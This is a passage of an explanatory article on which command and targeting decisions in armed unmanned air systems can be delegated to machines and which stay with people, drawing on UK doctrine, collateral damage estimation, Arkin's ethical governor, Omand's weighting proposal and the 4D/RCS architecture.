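# Delegating command decisions to machines in autonomous unmanned air systems, and which decisions stay with people

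## Command, control and authority in an unmanned air system

An unmanned air system (UAS) is an aircraft with no crew aboard, together with its control station, its data links and the people who run it. Armed forces use most of these systems to watch the ground and a smaller number to attack targets on it. Each mission involves many decisions, such as where to fly, which road to watch, whether the vehicle on the screen is a lawful target and whether to fire. Officers and aircrew have traditionally made nearly all of them. Software now does much of the flying, and in some weapons it also finds and tracks the target, so armed forces have to settle which decisions in the chain of command a machine may make, within what limits, and which a person must keep. In 2010, British defence scientists treated the holders of decisions in the chain as "authorized entities" and asked which of them could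 lawfully be non-human.

### The parts and the people

*Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine publication since archived, defines a UAS to include the aircraft and all the equipment, networks and personnel needed to control it. These parts may be thousands of miles apart. The ministry's example is the Reaper, an armed aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) flew over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. One crew launches it from a base in the Mediterranean. A second crew, at a home base, then takes over and flies it above the Middle East over a link that runs by fibre-optic cable to a satellite ground station in Germany and then by satellite to the aircraft.

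Control signals travel out along this path and video comes back. The RAF officer Edwards, in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, put the usual delay in remotely operated aircraft at one to five seconds. That delay matters a great deal when a supersonic missile is chasing the aircraft, though little when the aircraft is circling over a road. If the link fails, the aircraft follows a lost-link procedure, such as circling to regain the signal or flying home.

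The commander sets the aim of the mission and answers for it. The operators are usually a pilot and a sensor operator, supported by image analysts. Military lawyers review a system before it enters service under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. Crews can also take legal advice during a sortie.

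The designer shapes a mission before it begins by choosing what the crew sees on its screens and which functions run automatically. The ministry's reviewers therefore ask what data the crew does and does not receive, and how long the aircraft takes to respond to a control input. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, argues that the usual picture of a fully autonomous weapon omits military planning and the design requirements that affect how moral responsibility is traced afterwards.

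### One attack, from order to assessment

Suppose rockets are landing on a town and a joint force commander wants to stop them. The steps in this invented case follow British doctrine for tasking and using aircraft like the Reaper.

The commander decides the aim and how to share unmanned aircraft among competing tasks, since they are few and in demand. Units that need help ask for a piece of information or an effect, not for a particular aircraft. The air commander's staff turn the resulting allocation into an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions, and attach special instructions to it. Rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against what the force may use its weapons, come down the same chain. The UK applies the same rules of engagement and the same political authority to remotely piloted aircraft as to manned ones.

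The pilot directs the aircraft over the valley where the rockets come from while the sensor operator searches. Automated functions hold height, speed and position, and may also run the sensor. Machines can take over more of the search. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) sketched a scenario for the Royal Australian Air Force in which a Triton surveillance drone reorders its own sensor tasks when hostile ships appear. A second aircraft combines reports from several sources and tags vessels for attention. A human mission commander then judges whether the new priorities make sense.

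The sensor operator finds a truck with what looks like a launch rail. Before anyone can attack it, the crew and the analysts have to positively identify it as a military objective. They may have plenty of time for this. According to the ministry, one advantage of these aircraft is that crews can watch a target for long periods before an attack and get to know it and its surroundings.

Approval belongs to whoever holds the authority to engage under the rules of engagement, which may be a commander in a headquarters or, where the orders allow it, the crew itself. The legal adviser gives an opinion; the approving officer decides. Three rules of the law of armed conflict bear on the choice:

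- Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions require those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian losses to a minimum.

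In Visser's maritime scenario, the mission commander weighs proportionality and the reliability of the reports and may look for more information before recommending a strike.

The pilot then releases the weapon if nothing on the ground has changed. Some weapons continue to make decisions after release. Visser describes a cruise missile, the JASSM-ER, that refines its own approach and aim point on the way to a hardened building, but only the pilots decide whether to launch, abort or re-task it. After an attack, the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft often keeps it overhead to assess the damage, and the commander decides whether the attack has achieved its aim or a second one should follow.

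Machines already make some decisions in this ordinary attack. They hold the aircraft in place, point the sensor and perhaps steer the missile. Whoever approves the attack, rather than a machine, weighs a civilian's life against the military gain. That judgment depends heavily on what the crew and analysts concluded about the truck.

### Command and control, authority and responsibility

Command means setting aims and accepting responsibility for what follows, while control means making the system carry out those aims. A person exercises command by deciding that rocket fire must stop and that a strike on a truck is worth its risks, and control by keeping the camera on the truck. A person's rank does not determine which one they are exercising. Visser imagines a pair of F-35 crews who lose most contact with headquarters soon after they reach the area of operations. They weigh fuel, threats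 and the risk of collateral damage and choose to continue by a different route, so they are exercising command while flying their aircraft.

Authority is permission to make a decision, and responsibility is having to answer for the result. Armed forces try to keep the two together, and in Visser's account commanders receive responsibility and accountability along with their authority. Automation tends to separate them. In an aviation discussion recorded by the US National Academies, a speaker named Pritchett observed that current system architectures inherently create mismatches between a person's authority to act and their responsibility for the outcome. For instance, a supervisor might have to answer for an aircraft whose software acts before anyone can intervene.

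In its doctrine, the UK Ministry of Defence holds that legal responsibility may lie with the government, the chain of command and the last person to issue the command authorizing the activity. The ministry acknowledges that this assumes the system will continue to behave predictably after that command, and that predictability probably falls as the mission and its surroundings grow more complex. For long missions in complex settings, it therefore expects whoever holds legal responsibility to maintain some supervision throughout, which implies a two-way data link, though not necessarily a continuous one.

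The British account of responsibility relies on supervision, and this is hard to reconcile with one of the main military reasons for wanting more capable machines. Edwards values them partly because they could carry on where an enemy jams the link or no signal reaches. Supervision weakens as the machines become more useful for that purpose.

### "Automated", "autonomous" and the three loop terms

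The ministry defines an automated system as one that responds to sensor input by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. It defines an autonomous system as one that understands higher-level intent, perceives its surroundings and chooses among courses of action without depending on human oversight. The autonomous system's overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be. An aircraft that turns for home when its fuel drops to a set level is automated. One that was ordered to "keep that convoy safe" and decided for itself whom to watch and how to respond would be autonomous.

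By this standard, the ministry could state in 2017 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that the UK did not intend to develop them. Edwards uses an even stricter definition. Because the Greek root of "autonomous" means self-governing, he argues that a machine somebody has programmed or sent on a mission can never properly be called autonomous. He also thinks no commander would want a machine that met his definition.

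Such strict definitions exclude many systems. An aircraft that searches an area for one type of radar and attacks every match is arguably only automated, because it follows fixed rules, even though no person has approved the particular target. A policy against autonomous weapons would not cover it. The separate British commitment to keep weapons under human control might, depending on what "control" means. Britain's allies did not share one vocabulary either. JAPCC (2016), a NATO centre for the study of air power, noted that the alliance had no definition of an autonomous weapon and proposed tiers of automation as a common baseline.

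Naming the decision that the machine takes is more informative. Pilling's (2015) review for the Australian defence department, *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, distinguishes "firing autonomy", the ability to open fire without recourse to a human, from "target selection autonomy", the freedom to choose targets by the machine's own assessment of their military value. It reserves "full autonomy" for a system with both. The radar-hunting aircraft has firing autonomy but very little target selection autonomy, and these terms describe it better than either of the ministry's labels.

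Pilling also defined three terms for a person's role in relation to the machine's repeated cycle, or loop, of sensing, thinking and acting. With a human in the loop, a person approves each significant action, usually the decision to target, engage or fire. With a human on the loop, the machine needs no approval, but a person watches and should countermand any inappropriate decision. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts on its decisions without oversight.

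These terms describe single decisions better than whole aircraft. A Reaper crew is in the loop for weapon release, on the loop while the autopilot holds position, and out of the loop if the link drops and the aircraft flies itself home. The ministry warns that an operator who moves from controlling the aircraft directly to monitoring an automated control system will be less aware of what the aircraft is doing from moment to moment.

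The loop terms also miss decisions that people make beforehand. Phalanx, a gun system that entered service in the 1980s, has an automatic mode for destroying incoming rockets, because a crew would have no time to respond. Nobody approves each burst of fire, but a person has set the parameters within which the gun may shoot, and the ministry relies on this when it describes such weapons as under human control. Edwards found human approval before each weapon release attractive but possibly untenable in very fast combat, and thought it more likely that people would exercise oversight by setting the system's parameters. That may be enough for a gun that shoots at rockets. It is much more doubtful that a limit set hours or months earlier amounts to a judgement about a particular truck with a family living beside it.

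### Where the "authorized entity" comes from

Tony Gillespie and Robin West published "Requirements for Autonomous Unmanned Air Systems set by Legal Issues" in *The International C2 Journal* in 2010, when they worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research establishment. (C2 stands for command and control.) The article soon drew criticism from campaigners, and Drone Wars UK's *Drone Laws* (2011) quotes several of its main passages.

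Gillespie and West started from the ministry's policy, which was to make its aircraft more autonomous without taking people out of the chain of command and control. They treated four legal principles as system requirements, much like limits on weight or noise. The principles were distinction; proportionality; necessity, which permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires; and humanity, which forbids needless suffering. They then had to identify "which of the authorized entities in the UAS Command and Control chain" could become non-human while the system still met these requirements. They reasoned that people are well adapted to subjective, qualitative decisions and machines make good quantitative ones, so the next engineering step was to turn qualitative criteria into quantitative ones. They accepted that a fully autonomous armed system might never be acceptable.

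Drone Wars UK acknowledged that caveat but still objected that such research would enable the weapon the ministry had disclaimed. It pointed out that a recent doctrine note, in which the UK Ministry of Defence (2011) hoped to energise debate about unmanned aircraft, used almost exactly the same wording about raising automation. The campaigners had a point, because a method for replacing people in the chain one role at a time does not itself set a limit. The limit depends on how strictly the engineers and lawyers read the legal requirements.

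The method is still useful in practice because nobody has to decide whether a whole aircraft is "autonomous" before work can begin. An engineer and a lawyer can go through the attack on the rocket launcher role by role, asking what each role's decision requires and whether a machine could meet that standard.

The most questionable step is converting qualitative criteria into numbers. Edwards thought it extremely difficult to resolve the value judgements in proportionality with algorithms alone. But he accepted that if programmers and lawyers tried to codify these judgements, they might arrive at objective criteria that follow the law more accurately than present practice and could even be more restrictive.

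Later writers have used "authorized entity" in slightly different ways. Pilling defined it, without giving a source, as a human operator or a machine control element with authority to direct or control the system's functions or its mission. The ministry's 2017 doctrine applies the term to whoever is legally responsible, which can hardly be a machine. The two uses conflict only if authority and responsibility must always go together.

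Gillespie's *Systems Engineering for Ethical Autonomous Systems* (2019) offers product designers a method for handling the transfer of decisions from people to machines. His paper *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) describes a hierarchy of decision-making units, or nodes. Each node may be human, machine or a mixture, and each has an "authorized power", a fixed range of actions that it may take without asking its superior. The overriding requirement is that an enquiry must be able to trace responsibility for every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organization that used or supplied the system.

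The paper draws this requirement from legal opinion, including the final report of the English and Scottish Law Commissions on automated vehicles. The commissions regarded levels of autonomy as legally meaningless and treated a vehicle as either autonomous or not. The organizations that supply and maintain the driving system are responsible if the vehicle is autonomous, and the driver is responsible if it is not.

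An authorized entity is a person or machine with authority to take a specified decision in the chain of command, but that authority does not make a machine answerable for the result. In the attack on the rocket launcher, a program that classified vehicles could be an authorized entity with very limited authority. If it misclassified a farmer's lorry as a launcher, the enquiry would still have to hold a person answerable, whether the officer who relied on the classification, whoever set the program's limits, or a named role-holder at the firm that supplied it.

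## How command judgements differ from control-system decisions

When a program misidentifies a farmer's lorry as a rocket launcher and an officer approves the strike, they have made different kinds of decision. The program compared an image with patterns and reported a match, while the officer judged that destroying a launcher was worth the danger to the people living beside it. Gillespie and West's method of handing over one role at a time depends on distinguishing these two kinds of decision.

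A control-system decision involves comparing measured quantities with limits that people set beforehand. A command judgement involves weighing things that have no agreed measure, such as military advantage and expected civilian harm, against each other. The distinction depends on the kind of decision, not on who makes it, so a pilot who turns for home when the fuel gauge reaches a set mark is making a control-system decision.

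### Three tests and five decisions

A decision is quantitative if it passes three tests:

- Sensors or records can supply its inputs as measurements.
- People can fix its limits before the mission begins.
- Someone can check the result against a standard that everyone concerned already accepts.

Without measured inputs, a machine has nothing dependable to compare, and without fixed limits it has to set its own. Without an agreed standard, engineers cannot count the failures in a thousand trials to show that the machine is good enough to use. A decision that passes all three tests can still go wrong if a sensor fails or a designer chooses a poor limit, but an enquiry has a good chance of finding out which happened.

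| Decision | Measured inputs? | Limits fixed beforehand? | Agreed check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision | Yes: positions and speeds | Yes: a minimum separation | Yes: the recorded tracks |
| Rerouting for fuel | Yes for fuel, wind and distance; no for the value of staying | Yes for the reserve | Yes for the landing; no for the choice to leave |
| Classifying a vehicle | Yes for its appearance; often no for its use | Partly: a confidence threshold | Partly: labelled images or later inspection |
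| Judging whether expected civilian harm is excessive | Only an estimate of the harm | No | No |
| Abandoning a mission whose purpose has lapsed | A few signs, such as time elapsed | Partly: an expiry time or a recall signal | Rarely |

Avoiding a collision is the clearest control-system decision. Suppose an unmanned aircraft detects a helicopter 3 kilometres ahead, and the two are closing head-on at 150 metres per second, which leaves 20 seconds to impact. If the designers set the aircraft to turn when impact is 25 seconds away or less, it turns. When the two are not meeting head-on, the software also calculates how close they will pass. If r is the helicopter's position relative to the aircraft and v its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at time t = −(r · v)/(v · v), and the distance between them will then be |r + vt|. The software compares that distance with the minimum separation.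 The designers exercised their judgement earlier, when they weighed the danger of a collision against the nuisance of needless turns and settled on 25 seconds.

Calculating when an aircraft must turn back for fuel is nearly as simple. An aircraft 300 kilometres from base that flies at 150 kilometres an hour and burns 40 kilograms of fuel an hour needs 80 kilograms to get home. With a reserve of 30 kilograms, it should leave when it has 110 left. If a headwind cuts its speed over the ground to 120 kilometres an hour, it should leave with 130. But the aircraft may be watching over a patrol under fire, and the commander may prefer losing the aircraft to leaving the patrol without its video. Software can work out the latest safe time to leave and the added risk of staying ten minutes longer, but a person decides whether the patrol's need justifies that risk. The commander could also make this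 decision before take-off, for instance by letting the aircraft use half its reserve whenever friendly troops are under fire.

One part of classifying a vehicle is recognition, which engineers can test by counting how many launchers a program finds in a set of labelled images and how many other trucks it wrongly flags. These rates alone do not give the chance that a flagged truck is a launcher, which also depends on how rare launchers are. If the program flags 95% of launchers and 2% of other trucks, and 5 of the 1,000 trucks in a district are launchers, it will flag about 5 launchers and 20 other trucks. A flagged truck then has only about a one in five chance of being a launcher, and an operator who took that chance to be 95% would be badly wrong.

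Someone must also decide how much certainty an attack requires. According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, the law of armed conflict obliges whoever decides on an attack to be reasonably sure that the target is a military objective. Legal sources describe the required certainty in slightly different ways, sometimes depending on the decision. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat it as a threshold, the point at which an attacker is "certain enough". A program needs such a threshold, but a single figure such as 90% may not suit every attack. A commander might sensibly accept less certainty about a truck that is alone in the desert and about to fire on a town than about one parked outside a clinic. People can set separate thresholds in advance only for the situations they foresee.

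The vehicle's use is even harder to determine. A truck with a rail on its back may carry pipes. Analysts infer its use from where it has been and who has met it, and they may disagree.

Judging whether expected civilian harm is excessive fails all three tests. Analysts can estimate the harm, but the advantage of stopping a rocket attack has no unit and can't be weighed against lives on a common scale. Nobody has agreed how many civilian deaths are too many for destroying one launcher. The outcome doesn't show whether the judgement was right either, because attackers must judge proportionality before the attack, on the harm and advantage they expect, according to Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*. If a bus turns the corner after the weapon is released and twelve people die, the estimate was wrong, but the decision may still have been lawful. An attack can also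 be reckless even if it happens to hurt nobody.

It is hard for a machine to judge when to abandon a mission because its purpose has lapsed. If a commander sends an aircraft to stop rockets falling on a town, the machine can check for signs that this purpose has gone: the order has expired, headquarters has sent a recall, or no rocket has landed for two days. But two quiet days may mean that the launch crew has surrendered or that it is waiting for a delivery. Rockets may also keep falling after the townspeople have fled and enemy troops have moved in, when there is nobody left to protect. Expiry conditions will stop a mission from continuing after its plan is out of date, but they will not detect that its purpose has lapsed in a way nobody foresaw. That requires someone who remembers why the commander gave the order.

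### Collateral damage estimation

Armed forces have gone furthest in quantifying the judgement about civilian harm through collateral damage estimation, a set procedure for predicting what a particular weapon would do to the people and buildings around a target. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff described the American version in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009). A later edition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) presents the method through five basic questions. In outline, the work runs as follows:

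1. The analyst confirms what the target is and checks it against the no-strike list, a register of places such as hospitals and places of worship that the law protects from attack.
2. The analyst chooses a weapon and looks up its collateral effects radius, the distance from the aim point within which it could harm people or buildings. If no civilian building or gathering lies inside that circle, the estimate is low and the calculation can stop.
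3. If something does lie inside, the analyst looks for a way to spare it, such as a smaller warhead, a fuze that buries the blast, a different line of approach or a later hour.
4. If nothing works well enough, the analyst estimates casualties by multiplying the area affected by the number of people usually found in such an area at that time of day, and then by the fraction whom the weapon would probably kill or injure.
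5. The analyst passes the result to a commander with authority to accept that level of risk, who decides whether the harm would be excessive.

In an example with invented numbers, the truck with the launch rail has stopped 40 metres from a house. A large bomb with a radius of 100 metres would reach the house, while a small missile with a radius of 25 metres would not, so the analyst recommends the missile. The truck then moves to within 15 metres of the house, which puts 150 square metres of floor inside the missile's radius. If the tables list four people per 100 square metres at night, the analyst assumes six people are at home, and if the missile would kill or injure half of them, the estimate is three casualties. By day, with two people per 100 square metres, the estimate falls to one or two. Waiting until morning would halve the expected harm, but the truck may have fired by then.

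The analyst's work is quantitative and involves measuring distances, reading other values from tables, and following steps that a colleague could repeat. A syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) shows that the course materials for American analysts include software, reference tables of effects radii, and worksheets for estimating casualties and analysing aim points. Software could do most of the arithmetic unaided.

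The figure is still rough. Population tables describe an average house, and this one may be empty or full of wedding guests. A crew that has watched the house all day can correct the table. The American method also leaves out passers-by and secondary explosions, and the explosions matter a good deal when the target is a truck loaded with rockets.

Armed forces could check their casualty estimates by comparing them with actual casualties over many attacks. The US Department of Defense maintains that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, as Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, reported. According to a study that Defense Daily quotes elsewhere, recalibrating the process could correct a systematic underestimate of civilian casualties. Recalibration requires a count of the dead, but Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*,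 written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the UK Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. A force that does not record the harm it causes cannot know whether its estimates are right, and would have little basis for testing a machine that produced them.

France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes the casualty estimate as a "decision-support tool" whose result helps the decision-maker to weigh the risk against the expected military advantage. Even if the estimate of three casualties were perfect, the procedure would not establish the value of stopping the rockets or answer the main question, which is whether three casualties are too many.

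American forces once attached a number to that last step. The non-combatant casualty cut-off value was set for an operation, and any attack with expected civilian casualties above it needed higher-level approval. The US military removed the term from its joint doctrine in 2018. Some in the field had found the values restrictive, and Defense Daily reported that Lloyd Austin, later defense secretary, was known for giving commanders flexibility when a value limited an airstrike they wanted to carry out. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that the values were critical because, without them, commanders did not have to discuss which civilian casualties were acceptable.

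The casualty cut-off determined when a commander had to ask for higher approval. A machine could apply it instantly, but it did not define "excessive". Under a cut-off of five, an attack expected to kill one civilian could still be unlawful if the target were trivial, and an attack expected to kill six might be lawful if it stopped a massacre. A program that treated every attack below the cut-off as proportionate would have been using a rule about who decides to judge the attack itself.

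In an invented case on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, a commander working with an allied force has ninety seconds to authorise a strike. The collateral damage estimate proves sound, but the commander is troubled for six months afterwards by the question of which country's standard the decision was supposed to meet, since nobody had written that down. A more accurate estimate would not have answered that question.

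### Why "reasonable" gives firm limits low down and soft ones high up

In *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, Gillespie traces much of the difficulty to the word "reasonable". In the hierarchy he describes, each unit checks an option before acting on it, in effect asking whether the consequences are reasonable. He points out that this is a societal and legal term, not an engineering one. Engineers therefore have to build a check for something that only lawyers and the public can define.

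Designers can set clear technical bounds for most low-level tasks, to prevent physical harm and keep one task from interfering with a more important one. For example, the motor that points the camera must not turn past a certain angle, and the autopilot must not bank the aircraft so steeply that it stalls. These limits are firm because people agree on what a motor should do, and a test can show whether it stays within them.

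Limits are less exact at higher levels of decision-making, where a unit has to take account of laws and regulations. A court deciding whether a commander acted reasonably considers what the commander knew, what else was possible and how much time there was. It hears both sides and rules on that case, without setting a numerical limit that engineers could build into the next aircraft.

Gillespie sees the appeal of learning software at these levels, since it can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but he warns that it would weaken the check as a safeguard because its behaviour is unpredictable. He wants lawyers, social scientists and engineers to turn the soft limits into firm ones together, through repeated revision. In his example of what they might produce, a care robot offers an elderly person an approved medicine, and the person refuses, as the law allows. The robot offers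 it again five minutes later, and after several refusals it alerts someone outside because the case now needs a medical judgement. Designers can specify the interval and the number of refusals, but a clinician decides whether the refusal is dangerous.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. A government's order that no aircraft may cross a certain border comes from the top of the hierarchy but is firm. Recognising that a man on the ground is trying to surrender is among the softest decisions, but it may fall to the camera and its software, the lowest part of the system. A decision's place in the hierarchy gives a useful first guess about its kind, which the three tests still have to confirm.

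### The CNA dimensions as a sorting tool

Planners need a way to review a proposed transfer of authority without missing anything. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) of CNA, formerly the Center for Naval Analyses, tried to provide one for the US Navy. From hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, they drew up 565 "risk elements", each phrased as a question, and grouped them under thirteen "dimensions" to consider before transferring a decision to an autonomous system.

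Some of the dimensions suit measurement well. One limits a mission's duration and geographic extent so that earlier risk assessments still hold. Two concern audit logs, which record where data, software and hardware came from before the system enters service and what the system did in operation. Another is whether testing represented the depth and complexity of the environment where the system will operate. Under the command and control dimension, planners should ensure that the system can detect unintended consequences and shut down parts that do not behave as intended. The system must also be able to identify protected persons and objects, and must not intentionally harm them unlawfully.

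Other dimensions call for judgement. "Necessity of autonomy" requires a military advantage in proportion to any added risk. This test has much the same form as the proportionality rule, and it too has no units for measuring either side. "Degree of autonomy" concerns adjusting the machine's freedom as conditions and tolerance for risk change, and somebody has to decide how much risk to tolerate. "Human-machine teaming" is meant to ensure that people exercise judgement, particularly over the use of force.

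The remaining four mostly concern the organisation around the machine: common terminology, a human who is legally accountable at all times, training for everyone involved, and civil and natural rights when the system is not a lethal weapon.

A planner using the list to assess software that classifies vehicles would ask whether it had been tested on local farm lorries, whether its logs would show why it flagged a particular truck, and who answers for the result at each moment. These questions help separate recognition, which the software might do alone, from the decision to treat the truck as a target. They also cover matters that the three tests miss, since even a fully quantitative decision can be unfit for transfer if nobody has trained the crew or kept the records.

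Stumborg and colleagues wanted the acquisition staff who buy weapons to rewrite each question in their checklist as a "shall statement", a binding requirement on the contractor. This would turn ethical principles into "measurable and testable contractual obligations". The approach should work for audit logs, but it seems less likely to work for necessity. A contract could include the sentence "The system shall provide an advantage commensurate with its risk", but no test engineer could say whether an aircraft had met that requirement. They also recommend that the department rethink how it defines its terms, because subjective wording invites different interpretations. New definitions may help people understand one another but still not give them anything to measure.

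### Can a machine compute the judgement?

Several people have tried to go beyond sorting and compute the judgement itself. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known early attempt in the late 2000s with funding from the US Army. He argued that a robot could follow the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because it feels no anger and need not put its own survival first.

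Arkin's "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, sat between the weapon and the software that proposed attacks. It compared each proposed attack with a list of constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Some constraints prohibited force, for example near a protected site, and others obliged the robot to use it, for example against a target named in its orders. The governor blocked the attack unless at least one obligation applied and no prohibition did. If the attack passed, the governor searched the available weapons and firing positions for a combination whose expected civilian harm was acceptable given the target's military importance. If it found none, it withheld fire.

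One of his simulations drew on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when American forces saw a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and did not attack. The simulated governor also held fire, because a prohibition covered the cemetery. That was a control-system decision, since somebody had marked the cemetery on the map and the software only had to compare positions. The search for an acceptable combination involved judgement, and it could begin only once someone had supplied a value for the target's importance and a rule for how much harm that value would justify.

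A similar difficulty arises in later work, at the earlier step of choosing an ethical framework. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) presents formal models that compute a judgement on each possible decision and explain why the decision is ethically acceptable or not. It illustrates the approach with three ethical frameworks, including utilitarian ethics, which judges an act by its consequences, and deontological ethics, which judges it by duties. These frameworks can give different verdicts on the same attack. The program can compute each verdict, but someone has to choose which framework it should follow.

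Others doubted that code could capture such judgements. RUSI's *Lethal AI and Autonomy* (2018), a conference report from a British defence think tank, asks how anyone would code the right response to an eight-year-old child who was giving targeting information to terrorists. A sensor might establish every fact, including the child's age and what the child was transmitting, without making the right response any clearer. The report contends that coding alone would not be enough and that systems would have to be taught expected behaviour and moral boundaries.

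Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a policy commission on drones in 2014. It concluded that it would not be possible to programme lethal autonomous weapons for ground operations in a way consistent with the Geneva Conventions. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an essay adapted from a talk at the Cheltenham Science Festival, Omand (2026) says that recent advances in AI have changed his mind. He now thinks it should be possible to train a system to act ethically.

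A person approving an attack has to judge whether the target is legitimate, how good the intelligence is, and whether the civilian deaths the attack might cause are proportionate to what it would achieve. They also have to ask whether there is a less harmful way and whether there is time to wait. Omand regards these judgements as "weighted trade-offs between competing values" and sees nothing mystical in them. Commanders could assign the weights, and a trained system could find the best option under them. The system could also log the weights for others to audit and challenge, which is hardly possible with a decision that a soldier made in three seconds under fire. Omand does not consider machines moral agents, and he holds the commander who set the weights accountable if the machine gets it wrong.

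Someone must still choose the weights, and that choice can decide whether the machine attacks. Suppose a commander scores the advantage of destroying the rocket launcher at 6 out of 10, and the estimate is three civilian casualties. The machine attacks if A > kH, where A is the advantage, H the expected casualties and k the weight on each casualty. If k is 1.5, the harm counts as 4.5 and the machine attacks, but if k is 3, the harm counts as 9 and it holds fire. The facts are the same in both cases, and the arithmetic is correct. No sensor reading could show which k is right, and the score of 6 is also a matter of opinion.

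Omand would accept most of this, since he wants people to choose the weights. His proposal is therefore more modest than it first appears. The machine would apply a judgement that a commander had made in advance, with the worthwhile benefits of consistency and a written record. Today, two crews facing the same truck might decide differently without anyone learning why, whereas a written weight can be criticised before anyone dies. Omand also predicts that the machine would make fewer errors than people do, but he offers no trial results to support this.

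The record may be less clear than Omand hopes. In the example, k is a number that an auditor can read. But Omand also writes of moral reasoning that people have encoded through training, and a trained neural network does not normally hold a single readable figure for the worth of a civilian's life. Its designers would have to keep such figures in a separate formula or infer them from how the system behaved in tests.

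His examples also vary in how much judgement they require. He acknowledges that conflict at sea often poses easier ethical problems than conflict in a crowded city, and his most pressing case is a warship with seconds to respond to a drone swarm. That decision is similar to avoiding a collision, because the ship's sensors measure speed and heading and there may be no civilians nearby. If a system handled it well, that would be little evidence that it could handle the case of the truck beside the house.

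Participants in the wider dispute are partly addressing different questions. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, notes that supporters of autonomous weapons have generally claimed that they would produce ethically better outcomes than human control, a claim that could in principle be tested against evidence. Elke Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), objects to the starting point, so no choice of weights would answer her. She holds that responsibility in warfare remains human, and that people should ask whether their present actions are likely to lead to a more violent future before asking how to make weapons comply with the law.

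Omand's own scheme has a more immediate problem because he wants the weights to adapt to context, as rules of engagement do. If the commander adapts them, someone has to notice that the truck has stopped beside a school and change the weight before the machine fires, but the scheme is meant for occasions when nobody has time to do that. If the machine adapts them, the commander no longer knows which weights it will use and is much harder to hold accountable for them.

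## How authority is given to a machine and kept within limits

Omand's machine would attack whenever its weights favoured an attack. Armed forces can instead limit a machine to a list of permitted actions and bar all others, however well they score. In *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, Gillespie uses an American design for unmanned vehicles and builds such a list into every part of the system. Designers write some of the list when they build the aircraft, and the commander writes the rest before each flight. Most of the difficulties arise with the commander's part.

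### The 4D/RCS architecture

4D/RCS is a reference model, a general pattern for designing the control system of an unmanned vehicle. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed it in the 1990s for Demo III, an experimental vehicle programme. It combines NIST's Real-time Control System (RCS) with a German approach that models three dimensions of space plus time, as Albus explains in *4-D/RCS Reference Model Architecture for Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. An early version, Albus's *4-D/RCS* (1997), dealt with ground vehicles that work under supervision. *4D/RCS Version 2.0* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) presented the model as one for unmanned vehicle systems in general.

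Gillespie uses version 2.0 because it has a chain of command, running from a high headquarters down to the motors that move a vehicle's controls. Each node, or decision-making unit, has exactly one superior. Orders travel down only through this chain, but any higher level can access data from the sensors below. Nodes on the same level work to similar timescales. An autopilot might plan a few seconds ahead, a mission planner an hour and a commander a day.

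Each node has five parts:

- Sensory processing interprets what the sensors deliver and reports it upwards.
- The world model holds a running picture of the surroundings, in as much detail as the node's task needs, and predicts what would follow from each possible action.
- Value judgement compares those predictions with the node's criteria for success and ranks the options.
- The behaviour generator turns the chosen option into action by setting goals for the nodes below.
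- The knowledge database stores the information that all nodes on one level share.

The same description fits a person. For example, an image analyst interprets a picture, imagines what the truck might do next, decides which possibility matters most and tells the camera operator where to look. Gillespie relates the parts to a psychological model of how people make decisions, so one diagram can describe both people and programs.

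He defines authorized power as the "range of actions that a node is allowed to implement" without referral, "no other actions being allowed". This makes authority a list of permissions rather than prohibitions, so an action that nobody thought to forbid is still ruled out. The drawback is that a node must also leave undone any useful and harmless action that nobody thought to permit.

### One decision, from order to action

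Suppose the crew has found the truck with the launch rail. The crew orders the mission manager, a program aboard the aircraft, to keep the truck in view for the next 40 minutes and allows it to lose sight of the truck for no more than 5 minutes in total. The program may choose any route inside the mission area and any height between 3,000 and 6,000 metres. It may not cross the border to the north or release a weapon.

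The node first checks whether its authorized power covers the task. It covers watching a truck, so the node continues. If the order had been to destroy the truck, the node would have had to stop at this check.

Next the node forms several plans, and its world model predicts the result of each. Gillespie calls the number of predictions N. In this invented case N is 5:

| Plan | Predicted time out of sight | Meets the crew's criterion? | Within authorized power? |
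|---|---|---|---|
| Climb to 5,800 metres | 40 minutes, because of cloud | No | Not checked |
| Stay on the present circle | 12 minutes, behind a ridge | No | Not checked |
| Circle tightly to the south | 4 minutes | Yes | Not checked |
| Descend to 3,200 metres | 3 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Circle north of the ridge | None | Yes | No, it crosses the border |

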